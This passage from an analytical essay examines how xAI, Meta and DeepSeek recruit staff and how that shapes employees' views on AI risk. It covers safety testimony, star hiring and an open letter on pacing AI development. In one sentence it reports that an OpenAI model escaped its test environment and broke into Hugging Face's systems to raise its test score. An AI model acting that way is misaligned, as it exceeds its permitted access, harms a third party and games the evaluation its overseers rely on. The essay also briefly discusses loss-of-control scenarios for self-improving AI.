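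The AI unit, by then called SpaceXAI, became SpaceXSI in October after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). In November it laid off most of the team behind Grok Imagine, which had been one of the company's four core areas nine months earlier. The Information put the number of layoffs at around 60, though reports differ. Cutting most of a team at once removes people whether or not they are loyal or worried about AI risk, so it changes the staff a good deal without selecting very hard for any trait.

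### What two former employees told The Verge

The most direct testimony about safety at xAI comes from two anonymous sources in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). The journalist Hayden Field (not the Field who surveyed AI experts) interviewed them for The Verge in February 2026. One, who had left xAI earlier that year, said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." He said the company had let its safety team go and did little to review its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. He also said many colleagues were disillusioned by this and by Grok's turn to sexual content.

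The other had left before the February restructuring. He said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without any human review. He also said Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because Musk saw safety as a kind of censorship. He described how staff dealt with this: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

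Two anonymous sources are not many for a company of this size, and people who leave unhappily tend to remember the worst. But parts of their account have other support. Musk himself published the new organisation chart, which showed no safety team. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported that Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued xAI in June 2026, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety.

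The testimony is weaker as an explanation of why the founders left, though The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* linked the two. Field does not identify either source as a founder, and at least one of them had left before the February wave of departures. *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* (Ha, 2026) noted that at least 11 engineers and two founders announced their exits in that wave. Both sources also complained that xAI was forever catching up with its rivals. Among the departing staff who were named, Vahid Kazemi wrote that all AI labs were building the same thing and that it was boring. Several others were starting companies, which the SpaceX deal had made easier by turning their xAI shares into something more valuable.

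The explanations people gave under their own names for leaving also need some discounting, because someone who is about to raise money for a start-up and still owns shares in Musk's company has good reasons not to attack him. Musk's account and the sources' account could each be true of different people. He may have pushed some out for being slow, while others left because they disliked the product or could now afford to leave.

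The two sources complained mostly about sexual images, offensive answers and the lack of checks before release. A person can think that filters on rude jokes are censorship and still fear losing control of a superhuman AI. The habit of releasing changes without review is more worrying, since a lab that skips checks for ordinary harms is unlikely to be careful about rarer ones. But that habit is better evidence of xAI's practice than of what its staff believe.

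The remark about surviving by shutting up describes loyalty to decisions, enforced by fear. If it is accurate, outsiders can infer very little about staff opinion from a lack of open dissent, and xAI's absence from the July 2026 staff letter is hard to interpret for the same reason. One of the sources said that the company made many of its release decisions in a group chat that included Musk and the whole staff. Anyone who objected there would have done so in front of their boss and all their colleagues, so a lab run this way could look unanimous however it chose its staff. The same source described infighting among the leaders over which features to prioritise, and widespread disillusion below them, so private agreement was probably far from complete.

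### Loyalty to someone who fears AI

Musk's own record makes it doubtful that staff chosen for loyalty to him would be relaxed about AI risk. He has warned about AI since at least 2014, when he called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He then presented xAI as a safer alternative to the existing labs. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth about the universe would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting.

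An applicant who accepts this theory could read the advert's line about truth-seeking AI as a question about how to make AI safe, and could answer yes because they are frightened. Most AI safety researchers would find the theory unconvincing, since an AI could find people interesting without treating them well. But someone with a bad plan for avoiding a catastrophe can still think it has a high probability.

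Musk still seemed to believe the danger was real in 2026. At his first meeting with the whole Cursor staff in August, he reportedly said that AI models would inevitably become too advanced for humanity to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. This account is third-hand, since Pearl was summarising The Information, which relied on five anonymous insiders, but it is consistent with what Musk has said in public for years.

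An employee who followed Musk on this point would be far more worried than the median AI researcher, and would work as fast as possible because of it. Coxon described colleagues at Anthropic reasoning in much the same way, except that they trusted Anthropic to win the race. So xAI, which puts the most emphasis on speed of the labs compared here, and Anthropic, which has the clearest safety brand, could both employ people who are alarmed about AI and racing to build it. Staff at the two labs might give similar answers about how dangerous AI is, so it would be more useful to ask what evidence would persuade them to stop.

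The effect on employees depends on the kind of loyalty. Someone loyal to Musk could accept both his fear and his remedy. Someone who only follows decisions would carry out the remedy without necessarily sharing the fear. Someone devoted to the project of truth-seeking AI might conclude that Musk was damaging it, for instance by making Grok "unhinged", and then leave or object.

If many xAI employees take their estimate of AI risk from Musk, their agreement is no extra evidence that he is right, and if he is wrong, they all will be too. Their views could also shift together when he changes his mind, which would make the lab's consensus unstable. Nobody has measured how many people at xAI take their view from him, and those who joined for the computing power, the pay or the chance to work on hard problems may pay little attention to what he says about extinction.

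### Whether any view can settle

Shared opinions usually take time to form, and xAI's staff have not worked together for long. Suppose 40 percent of the people at a lab leave within a year. If the lab only replaces them, 60 percent of its staff at the end of the year were also there at the start, but if it doubles in size, the figure is 30 percent. The 40 percent is invented because xAI publishes no turnover figures, but turnover among its senior researchers was clearly very high in early 2026. Someone who joined in January 2026 and was still there at the end of March had seen at least seven founders leave, including the heads of several teams, who might have taught them how people at xAI thought.

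This makes it unlikely that older colleagues passed a settled view of risk on to newer ones. Ba could not do so after February, and the new chart showed no safety team that could replace him in that role. The new arrivals also had less in common than the founders did. They included physicists without AI experience, managers from SpaceX and the staff of an entire company that Musk had bought.

Turnover does less to prevent agreement that comes from a lab's leader. Musk states his opinions in public, so recruits can learn them before applying and keep hearing them after joining. A lab could replace most of its researchers every year and still have the same official view if the same person kept running it. New staff might repeat that view on their first day, before they have had time to decide whether they believe it.

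Fast attrition could also have changed the average view, but the direction is unclear. If the people Field's source called disillusioned left at a higher rate, concern about ordinary harms probably fell. Founders who left for health reasons, engineers who left out of boredom and video specialists who were laid off would not shift the average in any predictable way. A researcher surveying xAI now would have to treat former Cursor employees as a separate group, and would learn little about the people who built the early versions of Grok without finding them at Meta, OpenAI and their own start-ups.

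## Meta: recruiting researchers with proven records

xAI mostly chooses among people who apply. In 2025 Meta worked the other way round, deciding which researchers it wanted and then trying to hire them away from other companies. This is star recruitment: hiring a few researchers with outstanding records, usually from rivals and at very high pay. Meta was in a hurry because its latest model, Llama 4, had met a tepid reception. Someone who has helped to build a leading model knows which methods worked and, perhaps more usefully, which expensive ones failed.

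### From a list to a team

Mark Zuckerberg reportedly kept a "literal list" of the people he wanted (Lutz, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam*). Highly cited papers are an obvious place to find such names, but they are only a partial guide because labs publish little about how they build their best models. Meta has not published the list, but Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025, which introduced 11 of the recruits to staff, gives a fair idea of what he valued. In a copy on the site invest24, he describes people by the models they worked on and the teams they led. For example, he describes Shengjia Zhao as a co-creator of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3 who had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data.

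Zuckerberg then contacted researchers himself and hosted some of them. Employers normally use the hiring process to assess candidates, and Anthropic's includes a conversation about AI safety. Meta was recruiting people who already had excellent jobs, so much of the process consisted of candidates assessing Meta. It had little reason to ask what they thought about AI risk, and a fairly good reason not to, since an awkward interview might have put them off.

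Meta hired quickly and often in groups. The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025), whose headline misnames the superintelligence team, covers several weeks of these hires. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had left Google DeepMind to open OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, moved to Meta together in June. Four more OpenAI researchers signed on 27 June, according to Fortune. Reports in mid-July said that Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, who had moved together from Google to OpenAI in 2023, were moving together again to Meta. Changing jobs alongside trusted colleagues is less risky for a researcher, and Meta gets people who already know how to work together.

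| Recruit | Hired from | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | Co-creator of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3 |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI, earlier Google | Led OpenAI's perception team |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | Led a group for post-training, the later stage of training a model |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | Worked on OpenAI's core models |
| Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai | OpenAI, earlier Google DeepMind | Helped develop the Vision Transformer, a widely used design for image models |
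| Jason Wei, Hyung Won Chung | OpenAI, earlier Google | Reasoning models |
| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Coding and reasoning for the Gemini models |
| Ruoming Pang | Apple | Head of foundation models |
| Daniel Gross | Safe Superintelligence | Chief executive |

The leader Meta found for the group, Alexandr Wang, had proven himself by building a company. He was chief executive of Scale AI and became Meta's first chief AI officer when Meta made a $14.3 billion deal with Scale. Zuckerberg told staff that he considered Wang the most impressive founder of his generation. Goldman pointed out that Wang is not a computer scientist, which she thought Meta's many AI researchers might not like.

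OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said losing staff felt as though someone was breaking into the company's home, and called it "theft". OpenAI began to reconsider its staff's pay.

### The offers

The highest well-sourced figure came from Wired, which reported packages worth up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year. According to The Decoder's summary, Meta reportedly made at least ten such offers to OpenAI employees, mainly for leadership roles, and the offers included stock that vested immediately. The largest package would average $75 million a year, nearly 190 times the roughly $400,000 that Lutz gives as the median pay of Meta's research scientists. Lutz also cites the $300 million figure, but probably from the Wired report, so it isn't separate confirmation.

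Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and more than that in yearly pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called Altman's remarks "dishonest" and "exaggerated" at an internal meeting. Bosworth did not deny that some offers were enormous, but he said that only a small number of leaders got them and that the terms were more complicated than a cash bonus. Beyer denied having received a $100 million signing bonus himself.

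These statements can mostly be reconciled, because a recruit could receive $100 million of stock in the first year without a signing bonus. In that case Wired, Bosworth and Beyer would all be right, and Altman would be wrong mainly about the form of the payment. The best-known figure for an individual is Pang's package, reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years. Nobody has published the contracts, and the typical recruit may have received much less.

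In the summer of 2025, Meta approached staff at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded with several colleagues. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* reported at the time that "not one person has accepted". The article suggested that researchers could perhaps sense a lack of vision. It cited a report that Zuckerberg's pitch to recruits included how good a self-improving AI would become at recommending Reels, Meta's short videos.

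### Missionaries and mercenaries

In early July 2025 Altman told OpenAI's researchers that missionaries would beat mercenaries, and predicted that Meta's approach would cause deep cultural problems. He was writing to the people Meta was trying to hire, while OpenAI was raising pay to keep them, so he had a strong reason to make leaving look dishonourable. He may also have exaggerated Meta's offers. The Decoder thought it unclear whether he had really heard of $100 million bonuses or was trying to push Meta into paying more. Researchers who heard that colleagues were getting $100 million would find an offer of $20 million much less flattering.

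Altman could be right even though he runs a competitor. His remark was about which company would win, but it can easily be extended to suggest that if Meta hired mercenaries, its staff should worry less about AI risk than OpenAI's. That conclusion assumes that very high pay attracts people who care less about purpose, and that such people also worry less about the dangers of AI.

The first premise is probably true of job adverts. If a company advertises a huge salary, people who mainly want money will apply. But Meta chose its targets first and then offered them money, and in that case higher pay can have the opposite effect. Suppose every researcher on Zuckerberg's list would need some extra payment to leave a lab whose purpose they believe in, and that these sums are spread evenly between nothing and $200 million. If Meta offers each of them an extra $20 million, a tenth will accept, and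 on average they would have needed only $10 million to give up their attachment to their lab. If it offers $100 million, half will accept, and the average rises to $50 million. At $200 million everyone accepts, so the recruits are, on average, as devoted to their old lab's purpose as the whole list.

These sums are invented, but the reasoning holds for other distributions. A modest offer attracts only the people who care least about staying, while an enormous one also attracts people who care a great deal. One OpenAI employee told Wired that only a package of roughly the reported size would persuade them to move to Meta. This person could clearly be won over with money, but someone who cared only about money would have accepted far less. Others at OpenAI doubted that they would have as much influence at Meta, a concern that higher pay doesn't address.

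The people who accepted Meta's offers are also hard to classify as missionaries or mercenaries. Until June 2025 Zhao and his colleagues were missionaries by Altman's distinction, and an OpenAI engineer who was upset at losing four of them called them "talented and hardcore". Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai changed employer twice in about a year, which looks mercenary, though it also looks like three friends who care more about working together than about which company employs them. Gross was chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, which has a mission but no product. He was as likely as anyone to have taken his job for a purpose, but he left for Meta.

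The refusals at Thinking Machines fit Altman's story better, but they didn't last. Andrew Tulloch, one of its co-founders, had reportedly turned Meta down in the summer of 2025 but joined in October. Luke Metz went back to OpenAI in 2026 and then joined Meta that August, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) identifies him as another co-founder. His moves make him hard to classify as either a missionary or a mercenary, the distinction Altman drew. People who refused in 2025 also owned shares in a young company that might have made them rich, so refusing Meta's money was not necessarily a sacrifice.

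Early departures are hard to interpret. In August 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* that Yu was leaving after 14 months to start a company. He said he had come to see that something vital to humanity's future was getting very little attention and that he wanted to give it all his energy, but he didn't say what it was. According to the same report, Pang had already left. By September, Tulloch was leaving too, after waiting for Meta to launch its Muse models and assistant, according to Albergotti (2026) in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*.

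Someone who wanted only money would normally stay until all their stock had vested, but if Meta paid some recruits a large part of their package in the first year, as Wired reported, they could leave after 14 months with most of the money they came for. Yu's stated reason could be entirely sincere, but it would still have been easier to act on once he was wealthy. Tulloch's decision to wait for the launch suggests some loyalty to the project, unless his contract rewarded him for waiting. We can't calculate a retention rate from these few cases, because Meta has not said how many of its 2025 recruits remain.

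The second premise is weaker than the first. A sense of purpose need not have anything to do with danger. A researcher can be a missionary for curing disease or for building the most intelligent machine in history, and still think it silly to worry about extinction. By Coxon's account, the OpenAI staff whom Altman was calling missionaries had not absorbed how much was at stake. Someone can also take a job for the money and worry deeply about where the technology is going. Zhao took Meta's offer, and a year later he publicly warned of unprecedented risks. He is only one person, but he holds the most senior scientific job in Meta's AI division.

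We think the contrast between missionaries and mercenaries is nearly useless for predicting what Meta's staff believe about risk. It might predict how long they stay, but the evidence for that is thin.

### Importing the opinions of other labs

Zuckerberg chose researchers for their records, and a record in building models is weak evidence of what a researcher thinks of the dangers. In the formula for selection, r would be close to zero, so the best researchers at a lab would be about as concerned, on average, as the lab as a whole. Meta would then import whatever mix of opinions existed at the labs it hired from, which makes the recruits' previous labs a better guide to their views than their records.

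In another invented example, Meta takes 70 percent of its stars from a lab where half the researchers are concerned about catastrophic risk, 20 percent from a lab where 40 percent are, and 10 percent from a lab where 90 percent are. About 52 percent of the recruits will be concerned. If two of them share an office, there is about an even chance that only one is concerned, which is about as high as that chance can be. A company that hires this way should expect its stars to argue about risk, and shouldn't expect a company-wide view to form by itself.

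Researchers' records may be at least slightly related to their concern about AI risk. If Marks is right that concern rises with seniority, r is positive, and recruiting stars brings in people who are somewhat more worried than their former colleagues.

The other complication probably works in the opposite direction. Researchers who thought Meta careless about safety could refuse to join, and some conversations with Zuckerberg may have ended without an offer for that reason. In the personality research, attraction did more than selection to make organisations differ, and the same could easily be true here. Most of the 11 researchers in the memo came from OpenAI. Joel Pobar came from Anthropic, but he had previously spent 11 years at Meta. Meta may have wanted fewer people from Anthropic, or Anthropic's staff may have been harder to persuade. If they were harder to persuade, Anthropic's mission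 screening was also affecting who ended up at Meta.

The stars are also a small part of a division of thousands. Most of their colleagues joined Meta through ordinary hiring, long before anyone offered a researcher $100 million, so we can infer little about their opinions from those of the stars. The mix of opinions at the top also changed when Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic of extinction risk and for years Meta's best-known scientist, left in late 2025. Star recruitment mainly changed who held the senior jobs. Zhao joined in June 2025, and by late July Meta had named him chief scientist of the superintelligence group (Wagner, 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*).

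### The chief scientist and the chief executive

On 28 July 2026 Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from employees of frontier labs. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired the wording partly because people could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. A signature alone is therefore weak evidence of what someone believes about the risks.

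Zhao gave better evidence because he explained his views. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures from that day, includes his comment that society might not be ready for the rate of AI progress. He thought frontier labs were very close to AI that could exceed even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks". He wanted responsibility and thoughtfulness to drive its development.

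The same day, the New York Times published an interview in which Zuckerberg complained that other labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* (Knapp, 2026) reports that he said the debate needed some voices of realism. He also argued that tight control of AI would amount to "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* called this the clearest split of the week because it was within a single company.

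The split is real but narrower than the two headlines suggest, because Zuckerberg was not saying that advanced AI is safe. In July 2025 he had written that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*. Two weeks after the interview, he set out his position at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He discusses the concern that humanity could lose control of AI, and accepts that a self-improving system might effectively come to control more computing power than everyone else combined.

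The signatories think AI might improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, so the world may need a way to buy time. Zuckerberg instead worries most about a single superintelligence, or a few people in charge of one. He wants to give everyone their own superintelligent agent, so that the agents and the people directing them check each other. He warns that policies which delay American releases by even a month could add significant risk to the country's lead.

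Zuckerberg's argument depends on the agents being roughly equal in power and on people staying in charge of most of them. He admits that if one system improved itself far faster than the rest, the others could not keep it in check. He proposes that Meta and other companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while devoting most of it to people's own goals. He also says that if a self-improving AI shows any sign of harmful behaviour, the labs "should coordinate and adjust appropriately". To do this at short notice, they would probably need something like the tools that Zhao and the others were asking for, so Zuckerberg's view on this point may be closer to his chief scientist's than it sounds.

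The episode fits the idea that Meta's star recruits brought their opinions with them. Zhao came from OpenAI, and two of his most senior former colleagues there signed the same letter. They were Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Chen, who had described Meta's hiring as theft. Meta and OpenAI competed fiercely and took very different public positions on AI, but their chief scientists agreed on this request. Pobar also signed the letter.

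But Zhao could have reached his view after he moved. Days before the letter came out, an OpenAI model had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a test. That could have alarmed researchers regardless of where they had worked before. We would need to know what Zhao thought in June 2025 to separate the two explanations, and nobody at Meta seems to have had a reason to ask him.

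That day's copy listed 62 Meta employees who had signed, including Zhao, and the others did not all share his tone. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on the platform for safety evaluations, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and compared resisting it to playing chess against a superintelligence: "You will just lose." Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research, called deliberate pacing heavy-handed and potentially extreme, and thought it might never be necessary, but she signed because she wanted the tools to exist before a crisis.

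### Recruiting stars in safety

Song had been at Meta for about a month when she signed. In late June 2026 the company hired her, Bo Li, Sanmi Koyejo and other specialists from Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up the three had co-founded, to keep Meta's AI products and agents reliable for its billions of users. Hale (2026), in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*, reported Song's appointment under a headline about "economically valuable" agents, and nothing in the article suggests that Meta hired her to warn about catastrophe.

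This was star recruitment too, but here the researchers' records were linked to their views on AI risk. People seldom build a career in AI safety unless they think AI could be dangerous, and safety researchers in Field's survey of AI experts were far more concerned than people in industry. By hiring people for their record in safety, Meta was probably selecting for concern, whether or not it meant to. Li, by then a director of AI research, signed the July letter as well.

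The arrangement lasted about three months. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta had parted with the group. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that it "didn't work out as planned". According to the Korean journalist 전 (2026), in *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, Stone attributed this to a clash of working styles and said that the superintelligence division was still focused on safety, alignment and managing risk.

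No public evidence connects the dismissals with the letter, which two of the start-up's founders had signed about two months earlier, and founders of small companies often find it hard to work in very large ones. Whatever the cause, Meta lost a group of people who were probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues. By spending a few hundred million dollars, a company can bring in people with different opinions within weeks, but they can leave or lose their jobs nearly as fast.

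## DeepSeek: young graduates, home training and a shared aim

Whereas Meta paid for researchers who had already built leading models, DeepSeek filled its research team with new graduates and former interns, and hardly ever hired experienced professionals before 2025. People often describe its recruits as young Chinese graduates, which conflates three separate preferences: for youth, for a lack of industry experience, and for training in China.

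A lab could have any of these preferences without the others. A 24-year-old who has just left Stanford is young and inexperienced but trained abroad. A 28-year-old with six years at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is young and home-trained but experienced. A 50-year-old professor who has spent her whole career at Tsinghua University in Beijing is home-trained and new to industry but not young. The preferences could also affect views of AI risk differently. People in their first job have no other employer to compare DeepSeek with, while training abroad may expose researchers to other ideas about safety.

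### Liang's case for inexperience

In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Yu (2023) asked Liang Wenfeng whether DeepSeek would go overseas to poach people from labs such as OpenAI. Liang answered that a company with short-term goals is right to look for people who have done the job before, but that in the long term experience matters less than basic ability, creativity and love of the work. He said that experienced people will tell you at once how something should be done, while inexperienced people have to work it out by repeated attempts and end up with a solution that suits the current situation.

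The argument depends on how quickly a field changes. Knowing the usual method probably saves time over a few months, but after several years the method may be obsolete, and the people most used to it may be the slowest to drop it. Beginners, however, need time to become useful. Liang's example was his hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose two main salespeople were new to the industry. One had traded German machinery and the other had written software for a brokerage. By his account, they produced nothing in their first year, when a firm that needed sales within twelve months would have fired them both, and some results in their second.

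Beginners also repeat old mistakes, which can use up scarce computer chips. Liang accepted this and told Yu that innovation is inefficient and sometimes wasteful. He could be patient because High-Flyer was paying for the research. Meta wanted a better model quickly, so it had good reason to pay for people who already knew what didn't work. By Liang's own argument, both companies may have hired sensibly.

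Liang said he did not deliberately avoid experienced people, but DeepSeek seems to have been stricter in practice. In *DeepSeek's Secret to Success*, Tan quotes a headhunter who worked with the company as saying that it wanted three to five years of experience at most and passed over anyone with more than eight.

His case for youth is different, and is mostly about boldness. In July 2024 he told Yu that innovation starts with confidence, which he saw more often in young people. A year earlier he had said that most people can devote themselves completely to something when they are young, without thinking about what they will get out of it. The professor from Tsinghua would fit his argument about inexperience but not this one. But youth and inexperience are hard to separate among actual recruits. Someone who finishes a master's degree at 25 and has worked for five years is about 30, so the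 headhunter's rule would produce a young staff even if nobody at DeepSeek cared about age.

DeepSeek hardly seems to prefer domestic training for its own sake. Liang said in 2023 that a lab which doesn't insist on experience will find plenty of suitable people in China. In 2024 he said that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from overseas, and that DeepSeek could perhaps train top researchers itself. By 2026 he was arguing that it is more or less random which clever Chinese people go abroad, and that researchers in China lag behind mainly because they have fewer chips to experiment with. These arguments give a lab reason not to pay extra for foreign training, but no reason to avoid people who have it.

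### Counting the researchers

The Chinese business outlet LatePost analysed 172 researchers who had contributed to three generations of DeepSeek's models. Over 70 percent were under 30, and over 70 percent had only a bachelor's or master's degree, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary. So at least 40 percent must have been both under 30 and without a doctorate. Some of them were probably still working on one, because Liang had said his staff included doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year.

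These figures support the claim about youth, and also the one about inexperience, since few people under 30 have worked for eight years. It is harder to say how much of this is due to DeepSeek's hiring choices, because AI researchers are young at many companies. A fair comparison would need the same figures for its rivals.

The best data on training come from two studies by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston. In the first, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), they looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five main papers in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications that records authors' institutions. Their 2026 update for the Hoover Institution added two papers, bringing the total to 356 people. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could trace, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever been affiliated with Chinese institutions. Of the 31 people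 who worked on all seven papers, only 10 were in this group.

A small majority of the researchers seem to be home-trained, but the most regular authors mostly are not. Tan wrote that DeepSeek uses exclusively local talent, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The exact share is uncertain because 85 authors have no known affiliation. It would be about 65 percent if all of them were home-trained and about 41 percent if none were.

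Liang's remark about the V2 team also seems to conflict with the data, because the 31 regular authors all worked on V2. He may have meant only that nobody had moved back to China to join. The Hoover studies count any foreign institution on a person's record, however brief the stay. In the first study, 49 researchers had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for a single year. A doctoral student who spent a year as a visitor in California would count as trained abroad, but Liang might still call them local.

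Some of the foreign links are probably mistakes, because OpenAlex must work out who wrote each paper and many Chinese researchers share a name. The 2025 study lists Liang among people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although Tan writes that he never studied or worked outside mainland China. It also lists Bingxuan Wang among those who went to America and stayed, but LabIndex identifies him as a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, whom Tencent hired away in late 2025. One of the supposed current employers is a children's hospital in Boston. The authors averaged 61 publications each, a lot for a group mostly under 30. A few senior people could have raised the average, but so could papers by others with the same names.

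Such mix-ups would mostly give people foreign careers they never had, so the true share of domestically trained researchers may be higher than 53.5 percent. But someone who took a master's degree in London and published nothing there would be wrongly counted as entirely home-trained, which would push the true share lower. The regular authors' records are especially likely to show a foreign link, real or mistaken, because people who publish more have more chances to acquire one.

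Whether Guo Daya, a core author of DeepSeek's R1 model, counts as trained in China depends on the definition used. Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026) lists a bachelor's degree and a doctorate from Sun Yat-sen University in southern China, the doctorate jointly with Microsoft's Asian research lab. The profile also labels him a returnee, and the 2025 Hoover study describes his path as global. Anyone who counts Microsoft's lab in Beijing as a Chinese workplace would call him domestically trained.

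Author lists are also an imperfect guide to staff. Of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper, DeepSeek listed 148 under research and engineering, 30 under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance. The list therefore exaggerates the size of the research team, which LabIndex puts at a little over 100. The annotators are still relevant, since Liang said in 2026 that half of his most important researchers were labelling data.

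None of these studies can show directly whether DeepSeek favoured some applicants over others, because they cover only people it hired. Most applicants to a lab in Hangzhou have presumably never studied abroad. If 80 percent of them were home-trained, a lab with no preference would hire a staff that was about 80 percent home-trained, and a share of 53.5 percent would mean DeepSeek favoured people with foreign experience.

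### A vision nobody wrote down

In May 2026 Liang spent four hours talking to investors, and a transcript leaked in July. Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* carries the full Chinese text, with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. The transcript is probably close to what he said. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the leak made him so angry that he paused a new funding round.

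The transcript needs careful reading, especially in English. It gives the amount DeepSeek was raising as 五百亿, which is 500 times 100 million, or 50 billion yuan. *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (Yang, Liu and Osawa, 2026) gives the same total, so any English version with 500 billion is wrong by a factor of ten. The transcript also seems to contain misheard words. A note in the translation by Momentum Works, a research and consulting firm, explains "MILES" as a DeepSeek training framework, but the speaker was asking about catching up to a certain level, so he more likely meant Mythos, Anthropic's model. Liang was also addressing investors, whom he welcomes in his first sentence, rather than his staff, so he had good reason to make his team sound devoted.

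He told them that DeepSeek runs on a vision rather than on targets or an organisation chart. Nobody has written it down. He thought that each employee probably understood it a little differently but agreed on the general direction, which was to act with great goodwill towards the world and do something useful. In practice this means building artificial general intelligence (AGI), publishing the models and keeping them cheap. He said many employees cheered in the company's group chat when DeepSeek cut the price of one model by three quarters.

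According to Liang, the first few dozen employees weren't thinking about getting rich, and wouldn't have joined if they had been. He also said that he couldn't simply decide things himself. Before pushing a project, he looks for what people already agree on and want to do. He said he can steer them a little, but with very limited effect.

Other details make the consensus look less equal. LabIndex describes a research team with only two levels, Liang and everyone else. He attends every team's meetings, and the researchers, mostly born around 2000, call him "Boss Liang", though he behaves more like an academic supervisor. He also controls the company. A 25-year-old in their first job may sincerely agree with such a supervisor, or may not feel able to disagree. Liang might not be able to tell which, and investors listening to him could not.

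### Mission screening for a different mission

DeepSeek's hiring looks a lot like mission screening. In 2023 Liang said the company recruits people with the same values and then relies on its culture to keep them coordinated. In 2024 he said its hiring standard had always been passion and curiosity, and that many employees cared more about doing research than making money. In the English text of the 2023 interview, he also says there are no "missions", but he was talking about performance targets, so he probably meant assigned tasks.

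Anthropic and DeepSeek both want people who care about something more than money. Liang would probably be delighted to hire someone who would happily work for nothing to build AGI. But that person could give a poor answer to Anthropic's question about worthless stock, because in that scenario the company also gives up on AI, and they would lose the chance to build what they wanted most.

Several facts count against this reading. The tests that outsiders have described mostly measure ability. Tan writes that DeepSeek is known for rejecting people who won anything less than gold in programming or mathematics competitions. A gold medal may be a sign of curiosity, since few teenagers practise olympiad problems for years without enjoying them, but it is little evidence of a person's values. DeepSeek has no publicly known counterpart to Anthropic's culture interview. Liang thought that passionate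 people usually show it and often come looking for the company themselves, so most of the selection may happen when people decide to apply, before anyone screens them.

Joining also required less sacrifice than Liang's account suggests. Tan reports that DeepSeek offered higher salaries than ByteDance and promised computing power to whoever had the best ideas. The job might therefore have attracted researchers who wanted only money as well as those who wanted only to build AGI. Liang could be right about the first few dozen people, who joined an unknown company, but wrong about many who joined after it became famous.

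On balance, the reading holds for the early team and gets weaker with time. It matters for AI risk because DeepSeek's mission statement is about unravelling the mystery of AGI with curiosity and doesn't mention safety or the stakes for humanity, as the newsletter ChinaTalk noted in its introduction to the 2024 interview with Yu. A person who thinks AGI will probably end in disaster needs a special reason to help build it. Anthropic offers the reason that a careful company should get there first, but DeepSeek doesn't offer one, so the people most frightened of AGI are probably less likely to apply there.

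But its recruits also had to take AGI seriously at a time when, by Liang's account, China's technology industry had little confidence in frontier research. People who think AGI is a fantasy don't worry about it escaping human control. DeepSeek's staff could therefore be more concerned than ordinary Chinese software engineers and less concerned than Anthropic's staff, though nobody has published a survey comparing the three groups.

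A shared aim still leaves much room for disagreement. Liang said in 2024 that people at the company had no unified opinion on the route to AGI, and guessed it might take two, five or ten years. In 2026 he said perhaps half of them thought OpenAI was better than Anthropic. If staff who talk about AI all day disagree about the route and who is ahead, they may well disagree about the danger too.

### AI that saves effort

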